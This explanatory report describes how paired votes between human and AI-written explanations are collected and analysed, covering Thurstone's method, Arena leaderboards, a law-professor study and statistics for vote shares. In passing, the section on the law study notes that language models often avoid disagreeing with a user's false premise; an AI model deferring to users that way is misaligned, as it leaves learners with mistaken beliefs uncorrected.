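# Votes between human-written and AI-written explanations: how they are collected and what they measure

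## What a paired vote is

A paired vote is one reader's choice of the better of two answers to the same question. In many studies of artificial intelligence, one answer is by a person and the other is by a language model (an AI system, such as Gemini, Claude or ChatGPT, that writes text in reply to a prompt). Researchers count the votes and publish the result as a percentage, for instance that experts preferred the AI answer 75% of the time. Psychologists worked out the method of comparing things in pairs in the 1920s, and AI developers now use it both to rank their models and to train them.

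Take a pupil who asks why ice floats on water, and gets two replies.

> Answer A: Ice is less dense than liquid water. As water freezes, its molecules settle into an open lattice that takes up about 9% more room, so a block of ice weighs less than the same volume of water.

> Answer B: When people in a crowd link arms at full stretch, they fill a bigger space. Water molecules do much the same when they freeze, so ice is lighter for its size than water. Water is densest at 0 °C, just before it turns to ice.

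Suppose a physics teacher wrote text A and a language model wrote text B. Both are explanations, which here means answers meant to make a reader understand something. A bare fact, such as the density of ice, is not an explanation, and neither is a story or a finished lab report.

Ruth, a first-year chemistry student, reads both explanations and picks B. Her choice is one paired vote, and she is the voter, also called a rater, judge, evaluator or annotator in papers. If 100 people vote on this pair and 62 pick B, which the model wrote, the model's vote share is 62%. Many papers call this number the "win rate" or "preference rate".

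In a forced choice, the ballot offers only A and B, so a voter must pick one even when she finds the answers equally good. Other ballots let her declare a tie, and some also let her reject both answers. *Can the current trends of AI handle a full course of mathematics?* (2025) compared the researchers' own answers with an AI's on 16 questions that students had asked them over the years, and included "equal" and "neither" as options. The human answer led on 12 questions and the AI answer on one. The human answer was always option A, so any tendency to pick the first option would have favored it. With four options, an answer can also lead with well under half the votes, so these vote shares are hard to compare with those from a forced choice.

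Ruth did not know that a machine had written B. Hiding authorship from voters is called blinding, and without it her vote might reflect her opinion of machines as much as her opinion of the text. The teacher's answer is the human baseline, a term that also covers who wrote the answer and under what conditions. An explanation typed in two minutes between lessons is easier to beat than one a teacher has polished for years, so a 62% vote share against the first is weak evidence of how the AI's explanation would do against the second.

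### Guessing, scoring and marking

Researchers also give people like Ruth other tasks, and in a headline the results can look much like a vote share. Ruth voted for B because the picture of the crowd made the point memorable. When a researcher asks her to score each answer from 1 to 7, she gives both a 6, since A is exact but dry and B is vivid but loose. She then gets an answer key, which says that water is densest near 4 °C, not at 0 °C, and she marks A correct and B partly wrong. Finally, the researcher asks which text a machine wrote, and she wrongly picks A because of its textbook tone. Her answers don't contradict each other, because she was judging something different each time.

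Guessing who wrote a text is a detection task. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), 33 participants sorted research abstracts into human-written, human-written with AI edits, and AI-written, and did no better than chance on any of the three kinds. They labeled only about 10% of the texts as fully AI-written. We can't infer from these guesses which abstracts they would have preferred to read.

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, put both questions to the same 100 people. Each pair held a real answer from one of three question-and-answer sites (Zhihu, Quora and Reddit) and an answer by a language model. The annotators chose which answer looked more human-written and which they would rather "like" or endorse. They judged the model's answer more human in 6.7% of 134 pairs but preferred it in 60.4%. In more than half of the pairs, people preferred the AI answer while judging the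 other one more human. The researchers also tested a version of the AI answers with the over-explained passages rewritten. The share judged more human rose to 31.1%, while the share preferred rose only to 67.4%, and the margins of error for the two preference rates overlap. Both questions appeared on the same screen, so thinking about authorship may have influenced the preferences, which the researchers say they cannot rule out. Even so, the 54-point gap for the original AI answers is hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply vote for whatever sounds human.

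Scoring looks closer to voting, since one can turn two scores into a vote by asking which is higher. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, did this for 500 pairs of answers by Alpaca-7B, a small early model, and compared the outcome with votes that people had cast on the same pairs. The two methods gave different results in about 59% of cases. That number needs some unpacking:

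| Scores against votes | Share of the 500 pairs |
|---|---|
| Same result | 40.6% |
| Scores equal, vote picks a winner | 27.5% |
| Scores pick a winner, vote is a tie | 17.5% |
| Scores and vote pick opposite winners | 14.2% |

Most of the mismatch comes from ties, and outright reversals make up about one pair in seven. People also disagree with each other when the method stays the same. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's votes with the majority of three others, giving half credit where only one side had called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. With the same half credit, the scores and votes above agree in about 63% of cases. So much of the 59% may be ordinary disagreement over answers that were close to begin with, rather than an effect of changing the method.

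A vote doesn't record how much better the voter found one answer than the other. A voter who would have scored the answers 6 and 5 casts the same vote as one who would have scored them 7 and 1. A vote also doesn't record how good either answer is, since a forced choice between two poor answers still produces a winner.

Marking against a key also differs from voting in that someone has decided beforehand what counts as right. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses this difference to classify tests of language models, some of which compare the output with a "ground truth", a known correct answer, and others with human preference. A marker judges each answer separately, so both can pass or both can fail. The marker deducts marks for a false sentence whether or not it bothers anyone, but a false sentence affects a vote only if the voter notices it and minds. Ruth, for example,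 did not know about the 4 °C when she chose B.

### From handwriting to chatbots

The theory behind paired votes dates from 1927, when the Chicago psychologist Louis L. Thurstone published *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, on how to measure things without a physical scale. His examples include grey tones, weights, and the excellence of handwriting and children's drawings. The first requirement, he wrote, is to specify what people are to judge, so a vote on "which is better" that doesn't say in what respect would not meet it.

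Thurstone's idea starts from inconsistency. The same person who compares the same two handwriting samples on different days will not always choose the same one. He took this to mean that each sample produces an impression of excellence that varies from one occasion to the next around a typical value, and that the person picks whichever sample makes the stronger impression at that moment. If two samples are far apart in quality, the better one wins nearly every time. If they are close, the choices split. One can therefore work backwards from the split to the distance. In the simplest version, which assumes that impressions of every sample vary equally and independently, the rule is

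S₁ − S₂ = 1.414 × x₁₂

where S₁ and S₂ are the positions of the two samples on the scale, and x₁₂ is the number of standard deviations on a bell curve that corresponds to the share of choices for the first sample. An even split gives a distance of zero. The 62% in the ice example gives about 0.43, and 75% gives about 0.95, where 1 is the typical spread in the impression that a single sample makes. The rule assumes a forced choice, since Thurstone allowed no "equal" judgments.

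Thurstone built this for one person who judges each pair many times, whereas studies of AI answers usually have many people judge each pair once. He was more cautious about applying it to a group, which he thought was safe if the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular features of the samples. That condition can matter for explanations, because if half the voters love analogies and the other half can't stand them, the vote share can be near 50% even if the two answers made different impressions on every voter.

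In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone called the unit of his law of comparative judgment "frankly subjective" but stressed that it still permits checks of internal consistency. With three samples, for instance, the distance from the first to the second plus the distance from the second to the third should match the distance from the first to the third. A study that compares only "human" with "AI" yields one distance and has nothing to check it against.

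Developers of language models also took up the method, first for training. They show people two outputs and record which one they prefer. They then fit a second program, a reward model, to score the preferred output higher, and use its scores to steer the language model towards outputs that people would choose. Bansal and colleagues recount that researchers introduced the general technique in 2017 and others then applied it to language models. OpenAI's WebGPT, a question-answering system from 2021, is an early example. This training bears on every vote share in this field, because a model that has gone through it has been trained to win paired votes, while the teacher it is compared with has had no such practice.

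The second use is evaluation. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public website that started at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. A visitor types any question, receives answers from two anonymous models, votes, and only then learns the models' names. Chiang and colleagues counted about 240,000 votes by January 2024, and Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, puts the total at more than 10 million. The instructions leave the standard to the voter. In *How It Works*, Arena asks for the answer that "best fits your needs", and in *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, it asks which answer the visitor prefers.

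A vote tells researchers less than an answer key or a score would, but Chiang and colleagues give two reasons for using one. For many complex tasks nobody can establish a definitive correct answer, and it is hard to get a large crowd to apply one grading scale consistently. Both problems affect explanations. A key can list the facts about ice and density, but not the right analogy or how much a twelve-year-old needs to hear about lattices. In some subjects even the conclusion is open, which is why Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, had contract-law professors vote. About 75% of the votes went to the AI answers. In such cases an experienced reader can usually judge between two texts without spelling out the standard behind the judgment. However, nobody can look up whether the vote was right. Researchers can only check whether other voters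 agree, and voters may agree because they share a taste or a mistake.

### Votes between two models

In the largest collections of paired votes, including Arena's, both texts in each pair come from language models. These votes measure which model's answers people prefer, not whether people prefer them to human answers. Reports on AI often cite these results next to votes that do compare a model with a person.

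SciArena collected model-against-model votes. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and its university partners built the site for questions about scientific literature and closed its demo in July 2026. According to *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a researcher typed a question and the system retrieved 30 passages from papers. Two models, drawn at random from a pool of 23, each wrote an answer from those passages, and the software removed bold type and bullet points so that layout would not sway the vote. In the first phase, 102 researchers cast 13,204 votes: 6,041 for the answer labelled A, 6,242 for B, 734 ties and 187 for "both bad". About 35% of the questions asked for a conceptual explanation, so the material is close to this report's subject.

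On a sample of 400 pairs, a second expert from a neighbouring field made the same choice as the original voter 82% of the time, and voters who saw a pair again after two weeks or more repeated their own choice 94% of the time. These preferences are clearly consistent, and the voters' written comments give a rough idea of the reasons for them. Ai2's *SciArena* (2025) reports that 23.4% of the 985 comments mentioned the quality of citations, 19.1% mentioned completeness and depth, and only 5.0% mentioned factual accuracy. The last figure does not show that voters are indifferent to truth, since they can complain only of errors they notice, and a complaint about a non-existent reference could also be counted under citations.

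It is less certain whether these habits carry over to pairs with a human answer. They vary even between sites that compare only models. Zhao and colleagues found that SciArena's researchers favoured answers whose citations supported the text and marked down those whose citations were irrelevant or contradicted it. On Search Arena, a site for models with web search, users rewarded both kinds of citation almost equally. Human answers also add differences that the SciArena pairs were designed to keep out. A teacher does not work from the same 30 passages as the model, and no software converts the teacher's writing to the same plain format.

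These votes contain no information about how people compare with models. Leaderboards turn votes into a strength score for each model, usually with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula in which only the difference between two scores affects the predicted vote. Adding 100 points to every model's score would therefore leave every prediction unchanged. On SciArena's list from June 2025, OpenAI's o3 ranked first with 1,172.5 points, 92 more than Claude 4 Opus, and Llama 4 Scout ranked last with 861.9. These scores would be the same whether a working scientist's answers belonged above o3 or below Llama 4 Scout.

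The scientist can be placed on the list only if some of the pairs include the scientist's answers. In principle, pairing them with a single model's answers would be enough, since the formula would then predict the results against all the other models. That prediction holds only if voters compare a human text with a model's text by the same standard they use to compare two models' texts, which cannot be tested with votes on pairs of model texts.

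## How the pairs are made and the votes collected

Salinas and colleagues did pair human answers with AI answers in their study of contract-law professors. They also published the emails they sent to participants, the prompts they gave the models and the formulas behind their results, so readers can trace the 75% figure from the first invitation to the final count and see where a different decision could have changed it.

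The study grew out of an AI tutor that Julian Nyarko, the Stanford law professor who led it, gave his contracts students in the fall of 2024. In Stanford Law School's podcast interview *When AI Outperforms Law Professors*, he recalls that his team had to monitor every conversation and correct the tutor's mistakes, which were not rare. In the summer of 2025 he wanted to find out whether newer models could do without this supervision. He expected them to rank in the top third of a group of professors.

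### Sixteen professors

The researchers invited all 60 professors who had taught from the casebook *Studies in Contract Law* in the previous four years. (A casebook is a textbook made up largely of court decisions.) Sixteen professors from 14 law schools took part. Because they had all used the same book, they knew the same cases and could judge each other's answers. A broader sample of contracts teachers would have represented the profession better, but more of their disagreements might then have been about what to teach.

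Volunteers can differ from people who decline, so Salinas and colleagues compared the two groups using public information. Among the participants, 38% taught at one of the 14 top-ranked law schools and 94% had tenure. Among the 44 professors who did not take part, the figures were 16% and 80%. If professors at top-ranked schools write better answers, the models were compared with an unusually strong human baseline. But professors who already liked AI-written text may have been more willing to join, and public biographies can't be used to check this. The researchers accept that they measured the standard of "this particular subset of contracts instructors" and can't say how far it extends to others.

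The same 16 people wrote the questions and the human answers, and voted. They appear to be co-authors of the paper. Of its 21 authors, five are at Stanford and the other 16 come from 14 institutions. In their statement of contributions, Salinas and colleagues credit each of those 16 with data curation. They don't say outright that these are the participants, but the match is hard to explain otherwise. Three of the 16, Ian Ayres, Gregory Klass and Rebecca Stone, wrote the casebook.

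Voters who are also co-authors of the paper have reasons to care about the result. A striking result gets attention, while professional pride might lead them to favour the human answers. Blinding is the safeguard against both. Nyarko says that no professor told the team they could spot the AI answers, though he adds that this can never be totally excluded. Asking voters to guess which answers were AI-written, as Zhang and colleagues did, would have tested this directly, at the risk of influencing the votes. The professors never voted on their own answers. A separate panel of voters would have reduced the doubt further, but the researchers would have had to recruit it from the same pool of 60 or give up the shared casebook.

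### Forty questions

Professors submitted questions of the kind students ask after class or in office hours, two for each of four types. The researchers chose 40 of them, ten per type. The person who wrote a question also labeled it, for instance as having one clear answer or as depending on a vague legal standard.

| Type | Example | Labeled "clear answer" |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of a case or statute | What were the facts in *Ever-Tite Roofing v. Green*? | 9 of 10 |
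| Recall of doctrine | Does a counteroffer end the original offer? | 6 of 10 |
| Hypothetical | Someone promises $10,000 to the winner of a swim to Alcatraz, then revokes the offer when the swimmers are halfway. Can the winner claim the prize? | 8 of 10 |
| Policy | Why does contract law disfavor punitive damages? | 1 of 10 |

The last column shows that the professors labeled 24 of the 40 questions, including eight of the ten hypotheticals, as having a clear answer. This is surprising because Salinas and colleagues chose law for its open questions and treat hypotheticals as a prime example. For those 24 questions, the researchers could have written an answer key and graded both sides' answers for accuracy, as well as collecting votes.

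They also left out niche subjects and anything tied to one professor's lectures. This was fair to the professors, who don't all teach the same topics, but it probably helped the models too. Two of the questions mention *Hamer v. Sidway*, a famous case that a model's training text is likely to discuss many times. A question about one professor's lecture would have been much harder for a model without the lecture notes.

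Questions from real students might have contained more misunderstandings. Only two of the 40 questions were labeled "false premise". Salinas and colleagues point out that such questions may be difficult for language models, which often avoid disagreeing with the user, but two questions are too few to test this.

### Three minutes and ninety words

Each professor then answered ten questions that other people had written. The researchers asked them to answer as they would in office hours, spending no more than three minutes writing each answer and doing as little research as possible. They could express uncertainty. This produced 153 answers, about four per question.

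With an hour for each answer, a professor could have looked up the case and added the exceptions. The researchers defend the time limit as realistic because professors don't stop to do research in office hours either. They also let professors mark an answer if they had needed research or did not teach the subject. Professors marked 14 of the 153 answers, and excluding these hardly changed the vote shares. That check addresses unfamiliar subjects but not haste, which also affected the other 139 answers, so the models won against answers that professors wrote in a hurry.

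The law study's format also asked professors only to give an answer, which excluded some of what they do in an office. *The Uncomfortable Lesson of “Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers”*, a commentary on the study, points out that a professor might ask a follow-up question, work out what has confused the student, or hold back the answer to make the student think. Other researchers have collected votes on whole conversations. In *Evaluating Gemini in an arena for learning* (2025), educators compared two AI tutors after a session with each, and a mathematics specialist complained that one of them "simply gave the student the answers".

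Salinas and colleagues asked two Google products the same 40 questions. One was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was among the strongest models when the professors voted in August 2025. The other was NotebookLM, which runs largely on the same model but first looks up passages in documents the user supplies, in this case the casebook. The researchers picked Google because it had worked on improving its models' teaching, and they expected the Gemini family to do best. The vote share therefore compares carefully selected models with professors who happened to volunteer.

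Salinas and colleagues prompted both models to act as a contracts professor, to be brief and direct, and to leave out bullet points, filler and any restatement of the question. They consider their results "plausibly conservative" because they used default settings and did not tune the models any further. That is fair with respect to the settings, but the prompt suppressed several habits that can make a chatbot's answer tiresome or easy to recognize. A student who types only a question doesn't get that benefit.

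The prompt also set a length of 50 to 108 words, a range the researchers took from the middle half of the sample answers that professors had submitted with their questions. The ideal was around 90 words, the samples' average, and an answer could run to 155, the length of the longest sample, if the question needed nuance. Without a limit, the models might have written several times as much, and a vote between 90 words and 400 would partly reflect how much the voter wanted to read.

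This made the typical lengths similar, but not the lengths within each pair. About a quarter of the sample answers had fewer than 50 words, which is shorter than the prompt allowed the models' answers to be. If the professors' later answers varied as much, many pairs still matched a very short human answer with a medium-length AI answer. The researchers could have prevented this by giving the models a separate word count for each human answer.

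Before the vote, the researchers gave all the answers the same typography and formatting. They kept the words of praise and encouragement that people associate with chatbots, because many professors had used them too. Nyarko says they cut disclaimers in which the AI called itself a language model and recommended hiring a lawyer. These would have shown voters which answer was the AI's, but removing them also meant that voters judged a slightly tidier text than a student would have received.

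### The ballot

The professors voted on a website modeled on Chatbot Arena, which showed a question with two answers side by side. Software put each answer on the left or the right at random, so that any habit of favoring one side would help human and AI answers equally. The instructions defined the preferred answer as the one the professor would "rather give to a student who asks the question" in office hours or after class. The researchers asked voters to consider clarity, doctrinal accuracy and pedagogical usefulness, but to go with their overall judgment.

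The researchers also told voters that the aim was to compare professors with language models, so voters knew that AI had written some of the answers, but not which ones. To discourage guessing, the researchers warned that an opening such as "This is a great question!" was not a reliable sign of AI writing.

The ballot had no option for a tie. The researchers explained that votes on equally good answers would split about evenly in the total. This is true, but it means that the same share can reflect different numbers of actual preferences. Suppose voters had no preference in a fifth of the pairs and split those votes evenly. A 75% share for the AI answers would then mean that voters preferred the AI answer in 65% of pairs and the human answer in 15%.

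A graded scale would have shown the difference. In *LearnLM* (2024), Google had teaching experts compare AI tutors on a seven-point scale on four criteria, including which tutor taught better and which was more like a very good human tutor. The experts preferred Google's LearnLM to OpenAI's GPT-4o on all four, but more strongly on some than others. A single forced choice merges such distinctions into one vote, but it is quick, so the researchers could ask each person for many votes.

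Each professor was asked to vote on 150 pairs and offered 50 more as a bonus, and the median professor cast 200 votes. In trial runs, a vote took about 45 seconds on average, which is enough time to read two 90-word answers once but not to look up a case. All the pairs for one question came in a row, so voters saw the same answer several times in different pairs. In total, the professors cast 2,918 votes on 754 different pairs, just under four per pair.

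### What the professors chose

Gemini won 75.92% of the votes against the professors and NotebookLM won 74.75%, for a combined 75.33%. Results varied widely between professors, from 2.96% of votes against the models for the least successful to 51.15%, effectively a draw, for the most successful. In a Bradley-Terry ranking, the best professor came second, between Gemini and NotebookLM. If the researchers had recruited only that professor, they would have reported that people and AI were level, and with only the weakest, that AI won 97% of the votes.

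Results varied less between voters than between writers. The median voter chose the AI answer 75.81% of the time, and the voter who most favored the human answers chose the AI answer 56% of the time, so the overall result doesn't depend on a few voters who strongly preferred the AI answers.

In the abstract, Salinas and colleagues describe all 2,918 comparisons as being between human and AI answers, but in the methods they explain that some pairs consisted of two AI answers, and they report that NotebookLM won 40.36% of its votes against Gemini. The models' 75.33% share of the votes against human answers must therefore rest on fewer than 2,918 votes, though the researchers don't say how many fewer. This makes the result somewhat less precise than 2,918 votes would suggest. The share itself is still correct, because human answers only ever appeared opposite AI answers and the professors together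 won 24.67% of those votes, which leaves 75.33% for the models.

The type of question made little difference. Gemini's share ranged from 74.24% on hypotheticals to 77.17% on recall of cases and statutes, and NotebookLM's ranged from 72.69% to 76.80% on the same two types. The researchers also found no significant differences between questions with different labels, such as those with and without a clear answer. But this finding is weak for some labels, since only seven questions were labeled as involving a vague standard and only three as involving a missing or conflicting precedent.

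Access to the casebook did not visibly help NotebookLM either. It won 42.07% of votes against Gemini on questions that the casebook answers, barely more than its overall 40.36%. Salinas and colleagues suggest that Gemini may already contain enough first-year contract law, or that the relevant passage may have been hard to find in long chapters. They supplied the whole book in chapters, and shorter excerpts might have worked better.

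Voters could also flag either answer, or both, as bad enough to hinder learning. The researchers calculated the share of each answer's voters who flagged it, then averaged these shares. The average was 3.53% for AI answers (95% confidence interval 2.44 to 4.61%) and 12.06% for the professors' answers (9.02 to 15.10%). The professors again varied widely, from 1.00% to 39.75%, so at least one was flagged less often than either model. Without the professor at 39.75%, the human average would be about 10%.

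A flag is a voter's opinion, not a confirmed error. Flagging was optional, and voters saw each answer next to a competing one. An answer that omits an exception may look more misleading beside one that includes it than it would alone, so the flags may partly reflect the same comparison as the vote. Showing each answer separately would have avoided this.

### Whether the voters shared a standard

A vote share of 75% could reflect a shared professional standard or the professors' individual tastes. To find out which, Salinas and colleagues calculated how often two voters made the same choice, using the pairs of a Gemini answer and a professor's answer that at least two people had judged. Voters agreed about 77% of the time on policy questions, 68% on recall of cases and statutes, and 65% on the other two types.

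Some agreement is inevitable when one side is popular. If nine out of ten voters choose the AI answer, most of them agree with each other, whatever their reasons. The researchers therefore compared the agreement on each pair with a lower bound:

L = |1 − 2p|

where p is the share of voters who chose the AI answer. With p at Gemini's overall 0.759, the bound is 0.52, or 52%. Observed agreement was generally well above the bound, and Salinas and colleagues conclude that the professors applied a "tacit, but common" standard.

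The bound is too low for this purpose, because it is the least agreement that is possible and not the agreement one would expect by chance. Imagine voters who choose the AI answer 75.9% of the time but otherwise pay no attention to the texts. Two of them agree when both choose the AI answer or both choose the human one, which happens with probability

0.759² + 0.241² ≈ 0.63

Gemini's share varies so little between the question types that this figure stays between 0.62 and 0.65 for all four, so agreement of 65% or 68% is only slightly better than chance. Only the 77% on policy questions stands out, and it comes from ten questions.

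Another problem is that the researchers calculated the bound for each pair from the same votes as the agreement itself. A pair has about four voters on average. If four voters split two against two, p is 0.5 and the bound is zero. Two of the six possible pairings of voters still agree, so the observed agreement is 33%, which is above the bound even though the voters are as divided as they can be. If they split three to one, the agreement and the bound are both 50%, and if all four agree, both are 100%. With four voters, then, only an even split puts the agreement above the bound, so exceeding the bound can't be evidence of a shared standard.

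In another, more convincing analysis, they scored each human answer by how often it had won with all the other voters, then checked how the remaining voter had chosen. Voters picked the human answer more often when it had done well with their colleagues. Private taste doesn't easily explain this result or the gap between the professor who won 3% of votes and the one who won 51%. The professors evidently had some common idea of a good answer, though the study doesn't establish how strong it was.

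The researchers also considered whether especially good teachers might see flaws in the AI answers that others miss. They measured each professor's skill by how often the professor's own answers won. They found no significant trend, and professors who won often favored the AI answers about as much as the rest did. With 16 people, only a strong trend would have been visible.

### Length and style

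The models may have won because of how they write rather than because they explain better. To test this, Salinas and colleagues used a logistic regression, a formula that predicts an answer's chance of winning from how it differs from its competitor. They measured seven features that a program can count without understanding the text. The table converts their results into an answer's chance of winning an otherwise even vote when it is one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) higher than its competitor on a feature.

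| Feature | Coefficient | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.634 | 65% |
| Confident tone | 0.060 | 51% |
| Nuanced reasoning | 0.018 | 50% |
| Structure | −0.006 | 50% |
| Legal references | −0.058 | 49% |
| Clarity | −0.262 | 43% |
| Pedagogical support | −0.371 | 41% |

Only length, clarity and pedagogical support have statistically significant effects. Longer answers won more often, even though the prompt had kept the models to the professors' usual range. Answers that scored higher on clarity or pedagogical support won less often. "Clarity" here is the Flesch reading-ease score, which is higher for short words and short sentences and doesn't measure whether the explanation makes sense. "Pedagogical support" counts question marks and phrases that guide the student. In a 90-word answer, a question to the student takes up room that the explanation could have used.

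The researchers then used the seven features to predict how often the models would win. They sorted the votes into ten groups by how strongly the features favored the AI answer, and the models consistently won more often than predicted. The gap was largest in the group where style favored the AI answer least. Salinas and colleagues infer that the part of the advantage the features don't explain plausibly comes from content.

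"Plausibly" is justified because the regression shows only that these seven features don't account for everything. It doesn't measure typing errors, clumsy phrasing or poor flow, which are easy to produce in three minutes and easy for a reader to notice, so it could understate the role of style. It could also exaggerate that role, because length partly reflects content, and an answer that covers one more exception is longer. Nyarko's impression from reading the answers is that the AI ones were more complete and covered edge cases and exceptions to exceptions, while the professors often went straight to the point. Salinas and colleagues propose randomizing the style of answers in future work. If voters saw the same explanation in a short and a long version, or in a rough and a polished one, researchers could measure the effect of each change separately.

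The professors had time to judge only some of the models, so Salinas and colleagues had another language model, Llama-4 Maverick, vote on 42,652 more pairs. They first checked that it agreed with the majority of the professors about as often as the best-matching professor did. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first, and every model ranked above the human instructors.

### No students

The professors voted on single written answers, and no student read the answers or took a test. The ABA Journal's headline, *Artificial intelligence is better tutor than law profs, new study finds*, therefore goes beyond what the votes measured. Salinas and colleagues present the result only as an "encouraging first indication" about the quality of short answers and call for randomized trials in real courses. In Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*, Nyarko likewise says that how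 to use such tools to improve learning remains an open question.

A trial of that kind compares what students can do afterwards. *StudentBench* (2026) measured learning among people preparing for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, and found equivalent gains from AI and human tutoring. Its subject and format differ from the law study's, so the two results don't contradict each other. But a model can win three quarters of the votes on written answers without its students learning more than a human tutor's students.

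## How the vote share is computed and how certain it is

Suppose 15 people each compare 20 pairs of explanations, with one in each pair written by a teacher and the other by a language model. For each pair, they can vote for either explanation or call a tie. Of their 300 votes, 210 are for the AI explanation, 60 are for the human one and 30 are ties. Researchers could truthfully report four different vote shares for the AI from these numbers.

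| What counts for the AI | Calculation | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Wins only | 210 / 300 | 70% |
| Wins plus half of the ties | (210 + 15) / 300 | 75% |
| Wins, with ties left out of the total | 210 / 270 | 77.8% |
| Wins and ties | 240 / 300 | 80% |

The 70% is the share of votes in which people chose the AI answer. The teacher's answer got 20%, not the remaining 30%, because 10% of votes were ties. The 80% is the share in which voters found the AI answer at least as good, so it includes the ties. Measuring either side this way raises its score, and if every vote were a tie, both sides would score 100%.

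The 77.8% counts only the votes in which someone had a preference. The 75% counts a tie as half a win for each side, so the two sides' shares add up to 100%, but it moves towards 50% as ties become more common. If half of the 300 votes had been ties and the rest had split in the same proportions, the share counting ties as half a win would be about 64%, while the share without ties would still be 77.8%.

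*AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026), which studies AI systems that imitate judges' questions in practice hearings, calculates a strict win rate that counts only wins and a weighted one that gives partial credit for ties. The two rates were similar, and the order of the models was much the same under both. The way ties are counted is unlikely to change a ranking much, because it is the same for every model, but it can change a single reported percentage.

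A "tie" can mean that people disagreed about which answer was better, rather than that they found the answers equal. In the moot-court study, the weighted rate also counts pairs as ties when annotators had opposite preferences. *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (2026) has five people judge each item and takes the majority. If two choose one answer, two choose the other and one declares a tie, the item is recorded as a tie, although four of the five had a preference.

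Under a forced choice, each of the 30 undecided votes must go to either the AI or the human answer. Salinas and colleagues told their law professors to choose "even if it feels like a coin toss". If undecided voters do choose at random, about 15 votes go each way and the AI's share is near 75%, give or take about one percentage point. But they may follow a habit, such as picking the longer answer. If the AI's answers are usually longer, most of the 30 votes could go to the AI and raise its share towards 80%. A habit that favors the human answers could lower it towards 70%. Randomizing which answer appears on the left, as the law study did, keeps a habit of picking one side from favoring the AI or the human answers, but it doesn't correct for a habit of picking the longer answer.

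Ties may also depend more on the question than on the answers. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied three sets of votes between pairs of models, in which 30 to 40% of votes were ties. They had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 of the questions for difficulty and subjectivity. Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, but barely more likely between models with similar ratings than between models with different ratings. If the same applies to human and AI answers, leaving out ties disproportionately removes easy factual questions, and the 77.8% comes from a harder and more debatable set of questions than the one people voted on.

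From here on, the example uses a forced choice in which the ties split evenly, with 225 votes for the AI answer and 75 for the human one.

### The Wilson interval

Another 15 people would probably not have produced exactly 75%. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the share one would find with unlimited votes of the same kind. If researchers repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain that share.

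The Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin B. Wilson published in 1927, is a common choice for vote shares. If the true share is P, the shares observed in samples of n votes scatter around it with a typical error of √(P(1 − P)/n). The interval contains every value of P that lies within z typical errors of the observed share p, where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Finding the two ends means solving a quadratic equation, and the result is

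(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.75 and n = 300, the interval is centered at 0.747 and extends 0.049 on either side, from 69.8% to 79.6%.

A simpler formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives almost the same range, 70.1% to 79.9%. The difference matters when there are few votes or the result is lopsided. If ten out of ten voters choose the AI answer, the simple formula gives 100% with no uncertainty, while Wilson's gives 72% to 100%. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) compared such formulas on simulated test results with known true values. With 100 results per test, the simple interval contained the true value 92.5% of the time instead of the intended 95%. Wilson's interval came close to 95% even with much smaller samples.

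Wilson's formula assumes that each vote is a win or a loss. Counting ties as half a win makes the scores vary less, so the formula slightly overstates the uncertainty. For the original 210 wins, 60 losses and 30 ties, the margin is about 4.6 points, compared with 4.9 when every vote is treated as a win or a loss.

### Votes from the same person

Both formulas also assume that the votes are independent, and this assumption matters far more than which formula is used. The 300 votes come from only 15 people. Someone who likes long, orderly answers will like them in all 20 pairs, so that person's twentieth vote adds less information than their first.

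The survey statistician Leslie Kish expressed this loss as a "design effect", which *GYROval* (2026), a study of how to test language models for cultural values, recommends taking into account:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of votes per person and ρ (rho) is the correlation between two votes by the same person. If ρ is 0, knowing one of a person's votes doesn't help predict their next. If ρ is 1, each person always votes for the same side, so 20 votes from one person give no more information than one vote.

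With an overall share of 75%, even a correlation of 0.1 means that individual voters' long-run shares typically differ from the average by about 14 points. One voter might choose the AI 61% of the time and another 89%. If each voter casts 20 votes, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so 300 votes give an effective sample of 300 / 2.9, or about 103. At that sample size, the Wilson interval widens to about 66% to 82%.

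More votes from the same people help little, as the following table shows for the same correlation.

| Voters | Votes each | Total votes | Design effect | Equivalent independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 20 | 300 | 2.9 | 103 |
| 15 | 200 | 3,000 | 20.9 | 144 |
| 150 | 2 | 300 | 1.1 | 273 |

However many votes the 15 people cast, the vote share can never be more precise than it would be with 150 independent votes. Recruiting 150 people to cast two votes each gives a much more precise estimate with a tenth of the votes.

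The effect can be large in real data. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated margins of error for language models on reading tests that ask several questions about each passage. Allowing for the shared passages made the margin about three times as wide on the DROP test, but only 10% wider on RACE-H. The same mathematics applies to votes, with voters in place of passages.

In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) simulated comparisons between two models to see how many human ratings it would take to tell them apart. One of their data sets consists of social media comments that people rated for toxicity in batches of 20. When they ignored that the same people had rated every comment in a batch, 500 ratings seemed to be enough for a comparison based on accuracy. When they took this into account,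 they needed 2,500.

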